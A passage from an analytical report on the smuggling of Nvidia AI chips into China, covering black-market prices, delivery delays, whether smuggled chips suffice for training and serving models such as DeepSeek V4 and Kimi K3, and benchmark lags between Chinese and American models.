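Demand was also growing. The Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, reported that usage of their AI models in February and March was as much as six or seven times the December level, according to a Morgan Stanley note that Pan and colleagues cite. Under open trade, Chinese companies would have met this demand by buying more servers at roughly the American price, which rose by only 10%. The gap between the Chinese and American prices therefore measures how hard it is to get a server into China, whether supply fell or demand rose.

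Beijing caused part of that difficulty. The June article in Tom's Hardware attributes the shortage to both the American smuggling crackdown and a Chinese customs freeze on chips that Washington had approved. If H200s had been arriving freely, fewer buyers would have competed for smuggled B300s. The American controls therefore don't account for the whole premium, even on the B300, which only Washington blocks.

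The same article reports that servers with five-year-old A100 chips tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan, or $82,000. Many of these chips were probably in China before the first controls, so the increase seems to come from scarcity and has little to do with smugglers charging more for legal risk. A server's eight A100s amount to about 2.5 H100e, so at that price a buyer paid about $33,000 per H100e for used hardware, more than a new H100 cost in 2024.

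The November resale market elsewhere in Asia also suggests that getting servers into China was difficult. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reported that sellers were offering thousands of B300s after the remote-access rule. The chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, and rental prices in Asia had dipped. If smuggling were easy, traders would buy those chips and resell them in Shenzhen until prices in the two markets met. Instead, the highest asking price in China was more than $2 million above the American price. A week is not long for smugglers to react, though, so the gap may shrink.

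### Costs that the price leaves out

Nvidia told Reuters that it "does not provide any service or support" for smuggled servers. Nvidia has a reason to make these servers sound unreliable, but having no support for a million-dollar machine is still a real disadvantage. Local repairers partly make up for it. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent shops in China that salvage components from dead boards of banned chips and modify them by hand.

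Breakdowns work like a further price increase. If the premium is m and a share f of the chips is out of action because nobody can fix them, the buyer's effective premium is

(1 + m) ÷ (1 − f) − 1

If 10% of smuggled chips failed, a 50% premium would rise to 67% per working chip, and a 100% premium to 122%. The 10% figure is only an illustration, and the true share is unknown. Repair shops can probably keep single servers running more easily than a large cluster, which also needs a working network and cooling.

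Buyers mostly pay for seizures through higher prices. If officials seized one shipment in ten, smugglers would have to recover the loss from the other nine, adding about 11% to the hardware cost of each server delivered. The black-market price already includes this, so adding it again would count it twice. A buyer who has paid in advance and can't get the money back bears the loss directly.

Advance payment also exposes buyers to fraud. In mid-2025 some dealers were taking preorders for the B300 and promising quick delivery before Nvidia had launched it, according to TechChannel News' *Despite US curbs, $1b in Nvidia AI chips smuggled into China*. There seems to be no public estimate of how often such deals go wrong. Because the trade is legal inside China, a cheated buyer can presumably sue, which should make fraud less common than in most black markets.

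Many large Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear American sanctions, according to Pan and colleagues' sources. They can instead rent servers from a company that takes the risk, but rents had reached 190,000 yuan a month on one-year contracts by April. If that was for one B300 server, as seems likely, a year's rent came to about a third of the server's price.

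Renting chips inside China has not always been expensive. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a 2024 Financial Times finding that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to access in Chinese data centres than in the United States. This suggests that the controls did not make all compute in China expensive from the start. But low rents in 2024 don't show that new chips were cheap to buy, because a data centre that already owns its chips can rent them out cheaply if it has too few customers.

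Smuggled stock also tends to be mixed, from old A100s to new Blackwells. A buyer who takes whatever dealers offer needs spare parts and software settings for several kinds of chip. If a job gives every chip the same amount of work, the fast chips wait for the slow ones, so a B200 sharing a job with H100s would use only about 40% of its arithmetic speed. Engineers can divide the work unevenly, but that takes time they could spend on the AI model.

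### How long each generation takes to arrive

Smuggling has cut the wait for new chips to a few months. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips at the end of 2024. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the diversion of B200s began about four months later, in April 2025. They also say $510 million of servers from the scheme, not all of them B200s, reached China in April and May.

Chinese buyers seem to have waited no longer for the B300. Nvidia and its partners began shipping it in September 2025, and by the end of the year traders could quote a price for it in China. Those quotes don't prove that any had arrived, because dealers had been taking orders since the summer. But some had reached China by late 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported B300s inside the network of state-owned China Telecom.

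These gaps understate the delay for a typical buyer, because most smuggled units arrive long after the first. About half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from older generations, even though Blackwells were on sale all year. Large orders also take longer. The $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the servers were properly installed. A smuggler facing such a visit has to set the equipment up somewhere plausible before moving it.

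Not all American customers get new chips on launch day. Nvidia's largest customers buy early and smaller ones wait, so a Chinese company's delay should be compared with that of an American company of similar size. By that measure, a smaller Chinese company may have lost only a month or two by buying from a smuggler.

Chinese buyers could get the newer and better B300 on the black market sooner than they could get the H200 legally. According to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia had only just shipped its first H200s to China in late August 2026, more than seven months after BIS began reviewing licences case by case. Kessler's July testimony suggests that a handful came earlier. By late August, smuggled B300s had probably been on sale in China for more than half a year.

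Even a short delay sets buyers back, because the compute used in leading training runs grows about fivefold each year. At that pace, a cluster sized for a leading run but delivered four months late provides only about 58% of the compute such a run needs by then.

### Can rich buyers absorb the premium?

Critics can reply that Chinese buyers include some of the world's richest companies, and state-backed organizations that care more about strategy than profit. This is a serious objection at the premiums of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in about 280,000 chips in 2025. At about $31,000 per chip, the price of the servers in the Super Micro case, those chips would have cost just under $9 billion if bought lawfully. A premium of 50% to 100% would have added between $4 billion and $9 billion. Chinese companies spent about twice the higher figure on H20s, so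 they could clearly afford this. A 400% premium would have added $35 billion, which would be much harder to absorb.

Suppose that a company has a fixed budget of $1 billion for B300 servers, which cost $550,000 each at the American price:

| Premium | Price per server | Servers | Chips | Share of the lawful purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $550,000 | 1,818 | 14,500 | 100% |
| 50% | $825,000 | 1,212 | 9,700 | 67% |
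| 100% | $1.1 million | 909 | 7,300 | 50% |
| 400% | $2.75 million | 364 | 2,900 | 20% |

The loss is smaller if the same budget has to cover buildings, power and networking, because smugglers don't mark those up. If these cost another $275,000 per server (an invented figure), doubling the server price would cut the purchase by 40% instead of 50%. Delay makes the loss larger. A lab that pays a 50% premium and gets its chips four months late has two-thirds as many chips, each worth 58% as much relative to the leading training runs of the day. It ends up with about 39% of the relative compute that the same money would have bought lawfully at launch.

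A company with a flexible budget can spend more to get the chips it wants. Some buyers evidently can't, since Pan and colleagues report that the April prices pushed some companies to rent chips instead of buying them. Beijing also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in 2025 to help domestic suppliers, so some of the buyers best able to afford high prices aren't allowed to buy these chips.

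Subsidies also do less for China as a whole than for the company that receives them. If smugglers can deliver only a limited number of B300s a month, a subsidised company that outbids other Chinese companies takes chips they would have bought, which raises the price without increasing China's total. Extra money brings in more compute only if higher prices lead smugglers to deliver more chips, or if companies spend it on other sources of compute.

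Huawei's chips are the obvious alternative to smuggled ones, and their availability limits what buyers should be willing to pay smugglers. Semafor reported in April that some of China's biggest technology companies were scrambling to get them. It also reported Jensen Huang's argument that China's abundant green energy would let its companies make do with larger numbers of inefficient chips. If making do were easy, few buyers would pay double for a B300 with no warranty, though some may have been unable to get enough domestic chips.

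## Whether smuggled chips are enough to train the largest models

The total number of chips smuggled into China is a poor guide to what any one company there can train, because the chips in a large training run have to work together. Many of the known black-market buyers are small, so even a company with excellent researchers may own only a small share of the total.

### Why the chips have to be linked

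The chips in a training run have to combine their results after every batch of text. Models too big for one chip require more communication, because the chips must also exchange intermediate results while they process a batch.

*From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026) reports that chips running a large model spend up to half their time on communication. If a good cluster spends half its time this way, links five times slower would mean five seconds of waiting for every second of arithmetic, and the chips would be working only a sixth of the time. So 10,000 chips split among ten companies in ten cities can't do the job of 10,000 in one hall.

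A developer also needs the cluster for much longer than the final training run takes. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that this run may use a fifth or less of the compute that goes into a model. Experiments, smaller trial versions and later refinement use the rest.

### Orders of hundreds, sites of a million

Dealers in China have described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and occasionally 2,000 or more. The largest AI data centre in the world by computing capacity, Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips, calculated from two Epoch AI estimates. *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and *Huawei Horinger* puts the same site at 81,000 H100 equivalents.

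| Chips | H100e | Share of Colossus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One order of 300 H100s | 300 | 0.03% |
| One order of 2,400 H100s | 2,400 | 0.2% |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 7% |
| Chips that Nvidia's auditors could not find at Megaspeed | 111,000 | 10% |
| Alleged Super Micro scheme | 141,000 | 12% |
| All smuggling through 2025, central estimate | 660,000 | 57% |

Each of the two big cases involved enough chips for a cluster larger than Horinger, but nobody has shown that all the chips in either case went to one buyer. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors describe a network of brokers who moved the servers on to China, which suggests several buyers.

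In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner (2026) equates more than 450,000 smuggled chips with one to two leading supercomputers as of early 2026. That fits Epoch AI's data, in which the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site had 300,000 H100e in June 2025, so it would have had around 600,000 early the next year, about the same as all the chips that smugglers had delivered. By November 2026, those chips had little more than half the computing power of the largest site.

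But a Chinese company doesn't need to match Colossus 2 to train a strong model. Cunningham estimates what it took to train Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026. The usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × pieces of training text

where parameters are the model's internal numbers, and "active" ones are those the model uses for any given piece of text. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only about 104 billion at a time, which makes it much cheaper to train than its size implies. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used. Assuming 35 trillion pieces, the figure another Chinese company gave for its own model, Cunningham gets about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. In theory 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, could do that in around five days.

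The same work spread over 90 days would take about 2,800 of these chips, or roughly ten orders of 300. If the final run uses a fifth of the total computing, about 3,400 chips could do all the work on the model in a year. Real clusters lose time to failures and slow links, so the true numbers are probably at least twice as high. Even so, smugglers can supply enough chips for a model like Kimi K3, so limiting them to small orders is unlikely on its own to keep Chinese companies from training strong models.

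American developers' newest models probably take far more compute, but the companies don't publish the figures.

### What DeepSeek used

DeepSeek's chips have attracted as much scrutiny as any Chinese developer's. According to Kumar and Sahu, DeepSeek trained R1, the model that alarmed American investors in early 2025, mainly on H800s it had stockpiled while Nvidia could still sell them to China. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after reportedly failing to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips.

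The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* then reported, citing six unnamed people, that the company was developing that model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, the servers went first to data centres in South-East Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then allegedly took them apart, got the parts through customs under false pretences and rebuilt the servers in China. They reportedly chose eight-chip servers over Nvidia's larger 72-chip systems.

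Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched". DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* But Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that a senior Trump administration official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not explain how Washington knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips.

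DeepSeek released a preview of the model, V4, on April 24. The company said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, and Reuters later reported that some of the training had run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Cunningham points out that "training" covers several kinds of work. Pre-training, in which the model first learns from trillions of pieces of text, needs the most compute and the most tightly linked chips. Much of the later refinement consists of running the model many times and scoring its answers, which can be split among separate groups of chips.

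In a meeting transcript that leaked in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Cunningham finds that this many Huawei chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the refinement, but that nothing establishes that V4 was pre-trained on them.

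Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused a second round of fundraising (carried by Fortune, 2026). People familiar with the matter said this was partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports about his comments. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript at the time, but Liang's reported frustration means it is probably at least partly genuine.

DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips to run V4 is well supported, but the public evidence for smuggled Blackwells consists of unnamed sources and one official who gave no proof. The company's denial isn't strong evidence either, since admitting to using smuggled chips would risk American sanctions. The Information's report and the official's statement describe the same type of chip, and other reported cases show that smuggled Blackwells were available in China. It seems more likely than not that DeepSeek used some, but how much of V4 depended on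 them is unknown.

If The Information is right, the case counts against the controls. Judging by the estimate for Kimi K3, several thousand Blackwells would probably be enough to train a strong model. Even if authorities stopped nine shipments in ten, one well-connected company could still collect that many.

Defenders of export controls can point to DeepSeek's shortage of compute. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) puts the company's whole fleet at 20,000 chips. If all of them were Blackwells, that would be about 50,000 H100e, or 4% of Colossus 2. According to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang, told investors that a lack of compute kept Chinese labs from catching their American rivals. He was raising money, so he had a reason to say this, because investors can fix a shortage of compute more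 easily than a shortage of ideas. But he said it in a private meeting, and it matches what executives at other Chinese companies have said in public.

If DeepSeek's denial is true, the case provides little evidence about smuggling but is still a problem for defenders of the controls. It would mean the company trained V4 on H800s, which it could buy because the first version of the rules was too loose, and on Chinese chips that Washington can't take away.

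Meituan has gone further with Chinese chips. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham considers this technically feasible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. But LongCat performs well below the leading models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does as much training work as eight to ten of Huawei's Ascends, so a few thousand smuggled chips can matter even to a company with plenty of Huawei chips.

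### How far behind Chinese models are

The most careful measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government testing body. Its method gives every model an ability score θ and every test question a difficulty δ, and fits both so that

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

comes as close as possible to the actual results. This puts models on one scale even if they are nearly perfect on the easy tests. CAISI then asks when American models reached the score of the best Chinese one.

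CAISI (2026) tested the preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and found it about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggest a lag of about two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two that DeepSeek could not have trained on. On one of those two, which involves rewriting software in a different programming language, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

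Later tests don't support a steadily growing lag, although The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took the result as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In cyber skills it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills between closed models and the best open-weight ones (which anyone can download), down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

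Kimi K3 produced the most contradictory results. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best public American models in tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of software that users see. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) placed it about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. The blogger prefers Epoch AI's index because it accounts for how hard each test is, whereas coding and agent tasks make up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index.

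| Chinese model | Measurement | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro preview (April 2026) | CAISI, overall | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI, overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI, cyber | 4 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Arena, front-end coding | None (Kimi K3 ahead) |

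Kimi K3 did much worse on harder tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved on about 20.

Some well-known figures express the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October, and Kumar and Sahu cite a Stanford report that gave 2.7% as early as March. These figures can't all measure the same thing, and none can be converted into months. Percentage gaps also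 shrink when tests become too easy. In CAISI's test, V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on a set of competition mathematics problems, yet GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task across the whole suite were more than ten times higher.

These measurements show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Scaling01 also estimated that Chinese models would take about 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. More recently, in late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might reach nine months, and listed export controls among the causes.

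### What else explains the lag

It is hard to attribute the whole lag in Chinese models to the export controls, because the gap was wider when the controls were new. Stanford put it at more than 30 percentage points in May 2023, seven months after the first rules, when Chinese companies could still buy H800s. Kumar and Sahu stress that the gap in chips then grew while the gap in models shrank. The gap in models might have closed completely without the controls, but there is no way to check.

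A rough calculation also suggests that compute only partly explains the lag between Chinese and American models. If compute for leading training runs grows fivefold a year, the leading runs of six to eight months ago used between a third and a half as much compute as today's. Chinese developers would have about that share of their American rivals' compute if compute alone explained the lag. DeepSeek's reported fleet is far smaller than a third of what its largest American rivals have, so Chinese developers must be making up much of the difference in other ways.

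Efficient engineering can reduce the number of chips needed to train a model. In testimony to Congress in 2025, Allen traced some of DeepSeek's efficient methods to High-Flyer, the investment fund it grew out of, which had long worked on getting more out of its computers. But he rejected the claim that DeepSeek's success proved large numbers of advanced chips unnecessary.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also shortens Chinese developers' lag. Anthropic says it has traced such copying to Chinese labs, according to scaling01, although nobody outside the labs knows how much it helps. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at cyber attacks than at other tasks. Because distillation shortens the lag, the chip shortage may be hurting Chinese developers more than the lag implies. Denying chips also achieves less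 for as long as the copying continues.

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. With so much less income, they would probably have bought fewer chips than the American companies even without export controls, so some of their chip shortage and some of the lag would exist anyway. But the shortage also limits how many customers they can serve, so the controls are probably part of the reason their income is low.

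The role of talent is harder to judge. Scaling01 credits American labs with better people and data as well as more compute, but Chinese labs' efficiency shows that they have good engineers too. Comparing release dates also understates how far ahead American labs were, because Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

### If Beijing pooled the chips

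The smuggled chips belong to many owners, but the Chinese government could try to pool them for one developer. Half of the central estimate, 330,000 H100e, would make a cluster slightly larger than the biggest American site of June 2025, and all 660,000 would match the leading site of early 2026. In 90 days, the smaller pool could in theory do nearly 50 times the computation that Cunningham estimates for Kimi K3's pre-training, or about ten times at a fifth of that efficiency. Pooling would matter little for models like Kimi K3, which a few thousand Blackwells can train, but it could make a much larger model possible.

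Smuggled chips would be hard to combine to train one large model, because they come from several generations and many sit in servers that their owners bought one at a time, without the fast network of a large cluster. Most of them run Nvidia's software, though, which makes them easier to combine than Chinese-designed chips. Each Chinese maker has its own software and way of linking chips, and Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several brands.

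Linking data centres over long distances would avoid moving the chips. China already has a network that connects 40 cities, and its operators claim it reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. Introl is a vendor, and the claim does not establish that anyone could train a leading model this way. Developers can also let each site train alone for many steps before combining results, which needs less bandwidth but usually makes training less efficient.

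Pooling would also take chips away from the companies that now use them to serve customers, and those companies would resist. Meanwhile, their rivals abroad would keep building. If the largest American site keeps doubling in size every seven months, a pool that matched it at first would be a quarter of its size 14 months later, unless smugglers kept delivering chips on a much larger scale.

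## Whether smuggled chips are enough to serve AI to many users

A few thousand smuggled chips can train a strong model or run a copy of someone else's, but they could serve only a small part of a country's population. People who defend export controls despite smuggling rely on this argument more than any other.

### Why more use takes more chips

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It runs through its active parameters once for every token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 passes. Providers save a lot of computing by handling many requests together and storing text that comes up repeatedly, but serving twice as many users still takes roughly twice as much computing.

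Each user also needs more computing power than before. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Agents can multiply this, because a single instruction can trigger several calls to the model (TechNode, 2026), and each call may involve rereading everything the agent has gathered so far. China Mobile sells a cloud phone service with an agent and 50 million tokens a month for about 60 yuan, according to Xinhua's Korean-language article *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026). If a chat exchange takes 2,000 tokens, an invented figure, that allowance covers more than 800 exchanges a day, which only an agent would use.

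China's total AI use grew from just over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end of that year and 140 trillion in March 2026, according to official figures in an article published by the Fujian government (2026). By June it had passed 500 trillion, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

The last jump looks too steep. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, says that use in June was nearly four times that in December, which would put December's total at about 130 trillion tokens rather than 100 trillion. The agencies probably count differently. Their totals also cover models of every size, and a token from a small model takes far less computing than one from a large model.

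### Why memory matters more than speed

To write a token, a chip first has to read the model's parameters from its memory and then do arithmetic with them. The reading usually takes much longer. DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters in each pass, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). At one byte per parameter, an H100, which reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, needs 11 milliseconds to read them. The arithmetic, at about two operations per parameter, takes less than 0.04 milliseconds. (The whole model needs several chips, but splitting it up speeds up both steps.)

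Providers reduce the time a chip spends waiting for parameters to load by serving many users in one batch, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. But different requests use different parts of the model, and Aleph Alpha calculates that a large batch may need close to all 671 billion parameters. The chip must also store and reread a separate record of each user's conversation.

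This is why the H20 can serve users better than an H100, despite its much slower arithmetic. It reads about 4 trillion bytes a second from memory and has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. The advantage applies mainly to writing answers. The cloud company Verda explains that a chip can process the tokens of a prompt together, so arithmetic speed determines how soon the answer starts. The H20 therefore suits a chatbot that writes long answers better than an agent that reads long documents.

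Tests of the H100 and H200 also show how much memory matters, since the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, each H100 handled 74 tokens a second when every user received 50 a second. The companion *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 for the newer chip, 13 times as many. This is probably because R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s, while eight H200s have over 1,100. At peak throughput, when each user gets slower service, the H200 handled only about twice as many tokens as the H100. The best results for the two chips came from different software, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

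### What smugglers added in 2024

Smuggling mattered less for inference than for training in 2024. Grunewald and Fist's median estimates for CNAS were that smuggled chips made up 6% of the inference capacity China acquired that year (with a range of 1% to 30%) and 10% of the training capacity. The same smuggled chips made up a smaller share of inference capacity because legal H20s added much more to China's inference capacity than to its training capacity.

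The comparison covered H20s and Huawei's Ascend chips, whether made in China or by TSMC. It left out chips rented offshore and those China already had, so the 6% describes only the capacity China added domestically in one year. At the median, China got almost 16 times as much new inference capacity from other sources as from smugglers. Washington's decision to allow the H20 therefore did much more than smuggling to relieve an inference shortage in 2024.

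### How much use 660,000 H100e could support

The number of tokens that a stock of chips can process in a day is

tokens a day = chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400

It is hard to choose a rate for how many tokens each chip can process. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures that DeepSeek published from its own service. In 24 hours in February 2025, the service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, using an average of 1,814 H800 chips (226.75 servers with eight chips each). Each chip therefore processed about 428 million tokens a day, or 4,950 a second. More than half of the input tokens came from storage, which takes little computing. Excluding those tokens, the rate was about 2,770 a second.

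Independent tests give much lower rates. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) measured DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro on B200s, the chip that dealers advertised most in 2025. By June, the B200s processed nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt, again with 50 a second for each user. At 2.17 kilowatts per chip, that is about 1,085 tokens a second for a B200, or 430 per H100e.

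Applying each rate to Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e gives very different answers:

| Measurement | Tokens per second per H100e | Tokens a day (trillions) | Share of use, end of 2025 (100 trillion) | Share of use, June 2026 (500 trillion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 on H100s, 50 tokens a second per user | 74 | 4 | 4% | 1% |
| V4 Pro on B200s, 50 tokens a second per user | 430 | 25 | 25% | 5% |
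| R1 on H100s, peak throughput | 1,376 | 78 | 78% | 16% |
| DeepSeek's service, without stored input | 2,770 | 158 | 158% | 32% |
| DeepSeek's service, all tokens | 4,950 | 282 | 282% | 56% |

The low rates can't describe average use in China. At 430 tokens a second, serving 500 trillion tokens a day would take more than 13 million H100e, and ChinaTalk estimates that China had about 2.8 million, including rented chips. The stock has grown since, but by far less than fivefold. Chinese providers must be processing many more tokens per chip than in the tests, probably because much of the official total is stored input or comes from small models. DeepSeek's rates are therefore the better guide, although the company reported them itself and they are for a model smaller than today's leading ones.

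At those rates, the smuggled chips could have served all of China's use at the end of 2025, and between a third and a little over half of it in June 2026. This result favors critics of the controls more than the usual argument about inference suggests. But it assumes that none of the chips were used for training. If two-thirds of them served users, in line with the Institute for Progress's upper estimate for AI compute generally, the June share would fall to between a fifth and just under two-fifths.

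Even at DeepSeek's highest rate, 4,000 Blackwells would handle about 4 trillion tokens a day, under 1% of China's daily use in June. The Beijing government's *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens* (2026) describes a new data centre that handles about a third as many. China would need about 360 such sites to match its June use.

Growth in use is the bigger problem for smugglers. By CAICT's figures, daily use rose by about 375 trillion tokens between December and June. Serving that increase at DeepSeek's highest rate would require adding almost 880,000 H100e in half a year, while Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in all of 2025 is 480,000. Wider use of agents would increase the need further. If every subscriber used the full 50 million tokens a month in China Mobile's plan, all 660,000 H100e could serve about 170 million people, roughly an eighth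 of China's population.

### Signs of a shortage in 2026

The clearest case of rationing came in July, when Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 within days of releasing it. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia makes. Existing subscribers kept their access, though many users found the model noticeably slower than its top American rivals. A start-up with a sudden hit could run out of chips in any country, so this episode alone is weak evidence. But DeepSeek's founder described a similar problem at his own company to investors that month.

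Chinese model services have also become more expensive. CAICT's standardised average price rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, according to an AI-written summary of its report, 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). Restricted access to high-end chips is the most critical cost burden for Chinese AI data centres, according to an analysis cited by DIGITIMES reporter Nuying Huang in *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (2026).

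But companies have other reasons to charge more. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) attributes the increases to developers giving up a price war in search of better returns. *The AI token takeover in China* (The Business Times, 2026) describes a tradeoff between raising prices to ration scarce computing power and protect margins, and lowering them to win customers. DeepSeek, for example, cut the price of V4 Pro in the spring to a quarter of its earlier level. Even after the increases, Chinese services cost about a ninth as much as typical foreign models released in 2026, though the foreign models may also cost more to run.

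Response speed is a better test of a chip shortage than price, because a provider that is short of chips can serve more people by responding to each more slowly. In SemiAnalysis' H100 test, raising the speed from 30 to 100 tokens a second per user cut what a chip could handle by more than three-quarters. The Chinese services that CAICT monitored averaged 78 tokens a second in August 2026, against 113 for typical foreign models. That gap fits a shortage, but the Chinese average had doubled from 38 in 2025 even as use rose sharply, so any shortage these providers had was not making their services slower.

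China also has idle computing capacity. Its computing facilities were 71.4% utilised at the end of June, according to an industry ministry figure cited in Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). Amanda Liang's *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (2026) explains that advanced chips are scarce while weaker ones sit unused, because of incompatible software and poor matching of supply with demand. In November, a Shanghai data centre executive said that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

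The shortage therefore seems real but limited mainly to the best chips, the ones smugglers bring in. Beijing's block on H200s is part of the cause.

### Huawei chips, better software and rented capacity

Chinese companies are turning to Huawei for inference even where they prefer Nvidia for training. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had all placed bulk orders for Ascends by May, which raised prices by about 20%. Prices for smuggled B300s rose much more, but the Ascend increase suggests that domestic chips are not plentiful either. Serving customers on Ascends frees some Nvidia capacity for training, so Huawei's output and smuggled chips complement each other.

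Better software lets existing chips process more tokens. Shan and colleagues found that engineers raised the B200's throughput on V4 Pro by around 70% in about six weeks without changing the hardware. China as a whole seems to have made larger gains. The industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second) in June. A government speech, cited in a reader comment on ChinaTalk's article, put it at 1,590 at the end of 2025. If the two figures are comparable, capacity grew by 37% while token use grew almost fourfold, so each unit of capacity was handling nearly three times as many tokens. Some of that may come from switching to smaller models or using idle chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Larger models also offset part of the gain. Kimi K3 activates almost three times as many parameters at a time as DeepSeek V3.

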